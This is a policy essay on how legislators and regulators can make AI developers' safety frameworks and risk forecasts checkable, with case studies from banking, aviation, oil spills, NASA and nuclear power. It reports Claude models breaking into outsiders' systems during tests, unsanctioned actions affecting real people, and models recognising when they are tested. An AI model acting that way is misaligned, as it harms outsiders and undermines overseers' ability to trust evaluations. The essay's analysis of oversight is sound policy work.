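OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond its legal obligations, and its newer framework focuses on those obligations. A company with two such frameworks could put its most exact promises in the one it considers voluntary and argue that the state can't enforce them. Legislators could prevent this by defining "framework" to include everything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

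The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face hack, also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" shows what an exact promise would need. As written, the state could prove a breach only if OpenAI released a model while its own staff were recording that the risks were still too high. For biology, the clause could instead read:

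> The company will test every new model on two named biology tests with the model's safeguards off. If the model scores 50% or more on either, the company will not give anyone outside the company access until independent testers have tried 300 times to get usable answers to an agreed list of dangerous requests and failed every time. If an attempt succeeds, the company will fix the safeguards and restart the count. A named executive will sign the decision to release. The company will keep the test logs, the testers' report and the signed decision for five years.

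The numbers are illustrative, and specialists would choose better ones. Three hundred straight failures would suggest a true success rate below about 1%. More importantly, an inspector could find a breach in an afternoon by comparing the date of the testers' report with the date of the first customer's access.

A company can comply with an exact clause while knowing of some other way past its safeguards. The framework should therefore keep the original sentence as a general duty, with the exact clause as the minimum.

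### The case for flexibility

Companies and some policy researchers defend loose wording by arguing that AI changes faster than rules do. Microsoft writes in its framework that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues more broadly that the law should let developers design their own practices and give public bodies the means to verify them. Its reasons are that companies hold much of the expertise and that a government that acts too early may lock in bad policy.

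Fast change is a good reason to let companies revise their promises often, but not to let them make vague ones. Companies already revise often: xAI published five versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, and could have updated a number each time. Google DeepMind may have found research speed in 2020–2024 hard to measure, but it could have chosen a better baseline instead of dropping the figure. The verification that Singer and colleagues want also depends on exact wording, because nobody can verify compliance with a promise that relies on a word like "sufficiently".

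The defence is right that named tests eventually stop being useful, as OpenAI found when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. A clause that names a test should expire after about a year, and the company should have to replace the test sooner if models reach the maximum score.

Companies may promise less if the state can fine them for breaking exact promises. A law that punishes only broken promises can't prevent this, so the regulator has to prescribe the form the promises take. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. American states could require the same and let each company choose its own numbers. A company could still set an absurdly high threshold, but everyone would be able to see that it had.

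### What to require

A published safety framework, however long and careful, gives officials little reason by itself to change a decision, because it contains no evidence about any model. It becomes useful when officials compare it with test results or access logs and find that the company didn't do what it promised. They can then open an investigation or seek a fine.

Anyone can check the text of a published safety framework and its revisions, but outsiders can check compliance only if the wording allows it, and most current wording doesn't. The law should require developers to state, for each promise, what triggers it, what they will then do, who decides and which record would show a breach. At each release, the developer should list its promises and report which ones the model triggered and where the records are. Such a list would have revealed the missing risk tiers on the day OpenAI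 released the GPT-5.6 preview.

Frameworks are hard to compare because each company defines its own levels, so one company's "High" doesn't mean the same as another's. Common headings and units would help, even with different numbers under them. The framework requirement is worth keeping because the companies have already written these documents, so it adds little paperwork, and the documents are public, so there is little to leak. If legislators can add only one thing to it, they should require developers to file a redline and a list of changes before a revision takes effect. This would take almost no effort and would stop a company from quietly loosening a promise just before a release that would break it.

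## Handling developers' own risk forecasts

A safety framework sets out what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, but someone at the company still has to judge how dangerous the model is. California's SB 53 lets developers express that judgement however they like.

### Words, numbers and dates

Developers most often express their risk forecasts as a word. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic said the risk of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was "low".

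Developers' numerical risk forecasts tend to come from interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He was talking about AI in general, while the "low" rating covers one company's existing models, so the two don't contradict each other. An official who quoted either one as "Anthropic's estimate of the risk" would mislead people.

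Some forecasts specify a date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives around a 60% chance of fully autonomous self-improvement by AI before the end of 2028. Anyone can check in January 2029 whether it happened, if people agree by then on what "fully autonomous" means.

A safety case is a much longer, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the conclusion into smaller claims, so a critic can challenge the weakest one directly.

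### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

The November rating updates an earlier one, and most of the argument for it is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. The chapter on misalignment is built like a safety case, with eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that undetected severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Anthropic thinks that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

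Anthropic gives four lines of evidence that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of them. It thinks each line of evidence makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. If an official starts by estimating a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and three independent findings each halve the odds, the chance falls to 3%. But if a model that could fool its testers would produce all three findings anyway, they count as one finding, and the chance falls only to 11%. Experience with earlier models and tests of new ones share this weakness, because both depend on Anthropic noticing when something is wrong. The company lists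 a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

That limitation grew with Mythos 5.2, as the share of audit transcripts showing such awareness at work rose to 43%. cheema notes that Anthropic acknowledges this affects its confidence. The rating still stayed at "low", and outsiders can't tell how high the share would have to rise to change it.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low". In April 2026, Anthropic rated its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave the risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Two months later it deliberately raised the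 rating to "low", the same word it had earlier removed as an error.

A set of incidents led Anthropic to change its view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. In separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic released its next model, it said the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after such disclosures.

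One of the four break-ins dated from January, so the company made its April rating without knowing about an incident of the kind that later changed its mind. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed this break-in. The chemical and biological rating had a similar problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company retroactively revised its rating for known weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters that catch dangerous requests). In both cases an inspector could have found the missing fact in the company's own records, but the rating gave her no reason to look.

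### What outside reviewers added

Anthropic's risk reports have had more outside review than most, but the depth of that review varies a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning but not incidents the company missed.

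METR, a nonprofit, reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the rating based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. An official who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned about these flaws, or that METR's agreement depended on evidence outside the report.

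By autumn, the overlooked possibility had become the main dispute. Mowshowitz tentatively accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" for misalignment in Mythos 5.2. He described the company's ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes" that usually lead to good decisions. But he objected to Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model triggers that threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls just short of the required doubling, but its range of plausible figures extends well past 2. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company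 told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

When plausible estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, whether it counts as crossed depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Anthropic did not treat its threshold of 2 as crossed when the best outside estimate was 1.9. A reporting rule should specify in advance who has the burden of proof. The safer choice is to count a threshold as crossed whenever the developer's own range of plausible values includes it, although a developer could then avoid the threshold by reporting an implausibly narrow range.

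### How low is "low"?

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official bodies have since written scales to prevent such confusion, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a chance of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%.

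The same looseness affects a safety case, and it multiplies when claims combine. Take Anthropic's "very unlikely" for hidden misalignment and its "somewhat likely" for safeguards that would prevent the harm. If a reader takes these to mean 2% and 70%, the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. If she takes them to mean 15% and 55%, it is 0.15 × 0.45, or nearly 7%. Both readings are fair, and they differ by a factor of eleven. (Neither is the chance of a catastrophe, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything so harmful.)

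A regulator can make developers' risk forecasts comparable with little effort by publishing one scale and requiring every developer to use it. But developers may still give precise numbers based only on vague impressions.

### Probabilities without a track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that forecasters have to rely on personal judgement because they have neither past cases to count nor a theory to calculate from. Insurers estimate probabilities from past cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and nothing similar enough to stand in for them. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

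People whose personal judgement has produced accurate forecasts deserve some trust. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions shows little about skill with rare events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize mistakes on such events. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 1% to an event whose true chance is 0.01% has overestimated it a hundredfold, but on average this worsens her score by only about 0.0001. For comparison, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

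In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on other questions) still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI after months of discussion. The typical expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since checked the questions that came due by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants' accuracy on near-term questions had no clear relation to their views on extinction, so governments can't use it to identify the right extinction estimate.

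This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction, but the same exercise shows that people can check short-range forecasts and learn from them. Here, they learned that both groups had erred in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for forecasts of AI milestones, which they think are more useful.

Even a milestone forecast is hard to check without an agreed measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, contrasts METR's estimate of 1.9 with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast that research would speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's forecast looks too cautious, but even with numbers from both sides, nobody can confidently call it wrong, because METR's alternative analyses went as low as 1.1 and Brinsa reports that METR's team would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3.

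Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies even to the estimates of outside experts with no stake in the answer. A developer has a stake, since a higher risk rating can delay its product, so governments have little reason to trust its forecast if nobody can check it. But governments can't just wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. An official who allows a model is already relying on some estimate of the danger, even if it is unwritten.

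### Scoring twenty forecasts

Suppose a regulator asks a developer about twenty specific events over the next year, such as whether one of its agents will enter an outsider's system without permission. The developer gives each a 2% chance, and by the end of the year two have happened. If the developer's figures were right and the events were independent, it should have expected 0.4 events, and the chance of two or more was:

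1 − 0.98^20 − (20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19) ≈ 0.06

This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because about six in a hundred developers with sound forecasts would look this bad by chance.

A rival forecast helps officials judge the developer's. Suppose an outside evaluator had given each event a 10% chance. The probability of exactly two events would then be 28.5% under the evaluator's forecast and 5.3% under the developer's, a ratio of 5.4. After two events occurred, an official who had thought the forecasts equally credible should be about 84% confident in the evaluator's, assuming one of the two is right. An official who had thought the developer's forecast ten times as credible should still favor it, by a little under two to one.

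More questions make the result clearer. Six or more of a hundred events would happen only 1.5% of the time if each had a 2% chance, but 94% of the time if each had a 10% chance. A regulator could reach a hundred questions in five years with one company, or in one year by pooling five companies, though the pooled result would describe the industry rather than any one firm.

The two events may not be independent. If one faulty test environment caused both, they should count as one event. The chance of at least one event in twenty was 33%, so a single event would be no reason to doubt the forecaster. A regulator should record what caused each event before scoring the forecasts.

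A government can't score a forecast of a single rare catastrophe. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.01 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. It would take about 300 such years, with the risk unchanged throughout, for the evidence to favour the first forecast by twenty to one.

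Governments can partly judge a developer's forecasts of large disasters by scoring its forecasts of smaller events. A company that keeps underestimating how often its agents escape probably deserves less trust about worse outcomes too, but the tournament results are a reason not to rely on this. A good score on small events is even weaker evidence than a bad one, because large disasters may have different causes.

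### Reasons to ask anyway

The most obvious reason to demand forecasts from developers is that they know the most. For example, a regulator who read the private version of Anthropic's August report would have known more than the public about how close the company was to doubling its research speed. This advantage favours having developers file their forecasts confidentially.

But knowing a model well doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting its effects. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence about research speed and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine them. The developer's advantage is mostly in knowing more facts, so the argument supports demanding the evidence more strongly than it supports demanding the developer's conclusion.

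A written forecast also records what a company believed on a given date, which may matter in court, although SB 53's good-faith exemption limits this use. American securities law is stricter. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that investors may sue over a sincere opinion in a share-offering document if the company left out facts about how it formed that opinion and the omission made the opinion misleading. Anthropic used the words "may imminently meet" in a share-offering document.

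An AI law could copy this approach, within whatever limits the Constitution places on compelled opinions. A developer would be liable for hiding evidence that contradicted its forecast, but not for a forecast that turned out wrong. Lawyers would probably make forecasts vaguer in response, which is another reason for the rule to prescribe the questions and the scale.

Supporters of forecasts also argue that writing one forces a company to think, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as bad. But the benefit came from searching records for somebody else, which a law can require directly, and there is no evidence that choosing between "low" and "very low" uncovered anything.

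The last argument is that an alarming forecast is believable because it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI's judgement that Astra might be Critical did so, because it led the company to restrict its own work. Other alarming forecasts have hurt the developer less. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would not release its most powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly.

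A warning may even help to sell the product. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) summarises the cynical view that the company warned for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then sold a version to anyone with a credit card while preparing to offer shares. The investor filing is similarly ambiguous, since the "dramatically accelerated progress" that is a danger to a regulator may attract shareholders. An official should therefore look at what the company gave up. If it delayed a release or cut off its own staff's access, she can treat the forecast as an admission. If it gave up nothing, she should still investigate, because ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

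### Making a forecast that can fail

A regulator can get much more from a developer's risk forecast by asking for dated predictions, the supporting evidence, the strongest disagreement inside the company, and what would change the risk rating.

The regulator should write the questions that developers answer with dated predictions. A developer that chose its own questions could earn an excellent score by predicting that obviously implausible events will not happen.

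| Vague forecast | Question that someone can score | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| **"Misuse risk is low"** | How likely are outside testers to get a usable answer to any request on a secret list within 90 days of release? | The testers |
| **"The model is unlikely to act against our intentions"** | How likely is one of your agents to enter an outsider's system without permission by 30 June 2027? | The regulator, from logs and incident reports |
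| **"Our monitoring works"** | How likely are more than 10% of the flaws that government testers plant to get through? | The testers |
| **"The next model will be a modest improvement"** | What range will its score on this named test fall in, with 90% confidence? | Whoever runs the test |

The last column matters because a developer should not judge whether a forecast about itself came true. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the chance that Google DeepMind reports crossing one of its automated-research thresholds before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. This forecast has a date and a number, but DeepMind decides whether to report a crossing, so it could make the outcome "no" by staying silent. It has also already removed the figure of "2x" from one of those thresholds.

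Some forecasts will also change the outcomes they predict. If a developer forecasts a 30% chance that testers will break its safeguards and then strengthens those safeguards, the testers may fail, but the forecast was still useful. The form should therefore ask for the probability given the safeguards in place on the filing date, and developers should record any later changes to them.

A regulator should ask which facts a developer's risk forecast depends on and when someone last checked them. An inspector who read "the biological classifiers cover all traffic; last checked eleven months ago" would know to check that claim first.

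The developer should also file the individual estimates of everyone who worked on the assessment, without their names. If five people put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 5%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 0.9%. A single agreed word would hide the 5% estimate, and the official most needs to question the person who gave it. Publishing some disagreement has precedent. Bowman and colleagues released their 2025 report with one review by two named colleagues and another by METR. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, but that review can't replace either of the earlier ones, because a fault in Anthropic's models might also affect Claude.

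Finally, the developer should state in advance which observations would raise its risk rating. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic might have written that misalignment risk would rise from "low" to "moderate" if the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices in 60% of audit transcripts, or if an agent disabled its monitoring outside a test. These thresholds are only illustrative. Officials could then see how close the company was to its own thresholds, and hold it to the promised rating if it crossed one.

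A forecast should also name the models it covers and expire when staff begin using a more capable one. The August report described the company as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks a month is now quite a long time. He notes that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

### "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

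The FRONTIER Act would make a forecast part of a legal standard. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Rep. Trahan's office says this means mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

To apply this test, a verifier has to forecast both the harms and the benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the developer expects $50 billion of benefits. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. If the developer's economists raise their estimate of the benefits to $500 billion, the model passes at any chance below 5%, with the same safeguards. The definition in the summary also doesn't specify whose benefits count. Customers and shareholders may receive most of the gains from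 a model while other people bear much of the risk.

The standard is also too lenient on useful models. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion, and its benefits are worth $50 billion. It passes easily. Even if a new $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, saving $5 billion on average, the developer wouldn't have to adopt it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace safety law handles this better by requiring employers to reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

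Congress has a reasonable motive for weighing benefits against risks, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, but they rely on trials that measure both, and nobody can run such a trial for catastrophic risks. The verifier would see unredacted records and make the judgement in place of the developer, which would reduce the conflict of interest. But it would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than the developer does.

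How much danger the public should accept in return for better software is also a political choice, but a licensed body's certificate that a risk is "acceptable" would look like a technical finding and could easily gain authority it hasn't earned. Congress should set the highest tolerable risk itself, even if only roughly, and require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces. It should count only the benefits that a safer available model couldn't provide. The verifier would then report the evidence, a range of estimates and the assumptions that matter most, and leave the decision to an official whom voters can hold responsible.

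### Whether to require forecasts

A bare rating does badly on all four tests. It rarely changes a decision, because officials should act much the same whether a developer writes "low" or nothing. They can't check it, and one company's "low" may be another's "moderate". A rating takes little effort to write, but officials who trust it too much may skip an inspection, which could do serious harm. Legislators shouldn't add a requirement for overall ratings. Where one already exists, as in SB 53, the rating should appear after the evidence and under a separate heading.

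Dated predictions are much more useful, because officials can check them within a year and compare them across companies that answer the same questions. If a company's predictions are repeatedly far off, officials have a good reason to inspect it more often. Answering twenty questions twice a year would take a small team a few days, since the developer has already done most of the analysis. The answers should stay confidential until the date passes, because some would show attackers where the company expects its safeguards to fail.

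The list of facts behind a forecast passes the tests more easily than the forecast itself, and the law should require that list even if legislators drop everything else. Internal dissent and the conditions for changing a rating are harder to compare, but an inspector can use them to decide whom to question and what to watch. Developers should also have to tell the regulator within days when a forecast gets materially worse.

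A worsening forecast from a developer can by itself justify an inspection, a warning or a delay. Officials should not cancel a test or relax a safeguard because of a reassuring forecast, at least until the developer has answered about a hundred scored forecasting questions, and even then only for risks similar to those it has predicted well.

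## How self-assessments came to be over-trusted in other industries

Banks, aircraft makers, oil companies and NASA have judged the safety of their own work, and officials have often trusted those judgements more than the evidence justified.

A company's judgement can gain official weight in at least four ways. A law may refer to it, so that whatever the company writes has legal consequences. Filing it may protect the company from lawsuits or penalties. An agency may publish it without comment, which puts the government's name above the company's figures. Or a regulator with too few staff to form its own view may adopt the company's. All of this can happen without anyone being fooled, since an official who privately doubts a figure may still have to act on it.

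### When a law depends on a private judgement

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators used to sort loans into broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. The Basel II rules, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it needs. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and they withheld approval until they were comfortable with it.

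*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates of default rates with German loan records. If capital rules had used borrowers' actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, they would have required €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

Bad luck could explain some of that gap, but it can't explain why banks gave the same firm a lower chance of default when the estimate affected their capital. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same firm while only one bank's estimate affected its capital. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew how risky these loans were.

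Behn and colleagues saw no significant change in the estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules, so an inspector looking for doctored numbers would probably have found little. The understatement of risk was worse for loans made after the reform and for banks that were short of capital. The models seem to have become less accurate once money depended on their results. Behn and colleagues didn't weigh this against the reform's benefits, which may include extra lending. Regulators have since agreed that a bank's models can't reduce its overall capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

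Credit ratings are also private judgements, although borrowers pay agencies to make them instead of rating themselves. The economist White told the Senate that American regulators made these ratings matter by, for example, forbidding banks to hold bonds rated "speculative". Rules for insurers and pension funds followed. According to an article from Competition Policy International, the SEC created an official category of recognised rating agencies in 1975 and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it.

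Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls a credit rating required by regulation a "regulatory license". Investors need it because it gives a bond access to the market, even if it contains little information about the bond. He argues that as rules requiring ratings spread, the agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave very high ratings to risky securities linked to subprime mortgages. Partnoy has criticised the agencies since 1999, and he acknowledges that other scholars defend them, arguing that ratings did correlate with defaults overall.

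Credit rating agencies were also exempt from the rule that experts can usually be sued over their opinions in an American securities offering. In 2010 Congress repealed the exemption and told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents, and the SEC allowed issuers of asset-backed bonds to leave the ratings out. Seven years later, Partnoy found that regulations still referred to ratings and that institutions still relied on them mechanically. Once many rules rely on a private judgement, a legislature may not be able to end that reliance with one law.

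### When the regulator has little else

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

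The FAA would have scrutinised MCAS more closely if Boeing had classified it as safety-critical, but Boeing did not, according to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2016 a Boeing employee who was authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the test.

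The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing has since regained some of its authority. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA took over the final checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and ended Boeing's right to certify its own 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the job to Boeing. Comparing a company's checks with the government's is a sensible way to decide whether to trust the company. However, Boeing knew about the comparison, and it covered finished aircraft rather than designs, which is where MCAS went wrong.

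Regulators may require a company to plan for a serious accident and still approve an inadequate plan. Alaska's regulators insisted that Alyeska, the consortium that runs the state's oil pipeline, plan for a large spill as well as a small one. Alyeska objected, then supplied two pages on a spill of 8.4 million gallons. The regulators approved the plan. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) found that it assumed low waves, light winds, flawless communications and perfect coordination. According to the plan, crews would recover half of the oil at sea, and only about 5% would remain in the environment.

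In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska's only barge for carrying floating barriers was empty, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour.

Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents". In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he explains that the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to a huge spill in open water, where none ever had. Guillén (2001), a review of Clarke's book on the subject, complains that the book is unclear about whether these plans have no effect or make disasters worse by making people less vigilant, and suspects the latter. A better plan might not have saved much of Alaska's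 coast, since Clarke doubts that any quantity of barriers could have contained the oil. But officials would have learned from an honest one, while they could still demand safer tankers, that nobody could clean up a spill of that size.

### When past success counts as proof

NASA had no outside regulator for the space shuttle, so its managers' judgement was the official one. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman observed that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

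The managers' figure had little basis in the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

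Officials also treated earlier flights as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But Feynman saw the erosion as a warning, because the seals were not designed to erode at all.

The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger's last one were very weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, 24 successes in a row were almost certain. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance was still 79% (0.99^24), so the record favoured the managers' figure by only 1.27 to one. The loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

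Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. A news story quoted on collectSPACE describes a later NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. These figures were calculated in hindsight and may be somewhat high, because at those odds NASA had only a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell significantly only after accidents had made those causes obvious.

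### Required reports that helped

Nuclear risk assessment also began with too much confidence. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study estimating that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The estimate came from the government, but the agency that commissioned it had also promoted nuclear power. In 1978 a panel of outside reviewers found the method useful but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

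Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then used operating records to make a new estimate. They collected reports of things that had gone wrong at reactors from 1969 to 1979, such as a failed pump, and estimated for each event the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too:

rate of core damage ≈ (sum of those chances) ÷ (total years of reactor operation)

For example, if 50 events over 500 reactor-years each had a 1% chance of damaging a core, the estimated rate would be 0.5 ÷ 500, or one damaged core per 1,000 reactor-years. The actual result, published in 1982, was between about one per 600 reactor-years and one per 220, more than 30 times the 1975 estimate. The industry thought this was much too high, but the two sides could now argue about particular events. American regulators still analyse reactor events this way. Plant owners now make their own risk estimates,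 which are reviewed by outside engineers and updated with operating data. These estimates can still miss a shared cause of failure, such as the tsunami that disabled several reactors' safeguards at Fukushima in 2011.

The Toxics Release Inventory involves much less checking. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and chemical companies, regulators and environmentalists all called the programme a success. The published figures made it easy for local people to compare nearby factories and put pressure on the worst polluters.

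It is uncertain how much of the fall in reported releases was real. The figures are largely the companies' own estimates, and the EPA inspected only about 3% of firms a year. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that where firms had reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Reporting can improve, as *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found for lead. But the Transparency Policy Project points out that pounds don't show how toxic a release is or who is exposed to it. A factory could halve its total by switching to a smaller quantity of a more toxic chemical.

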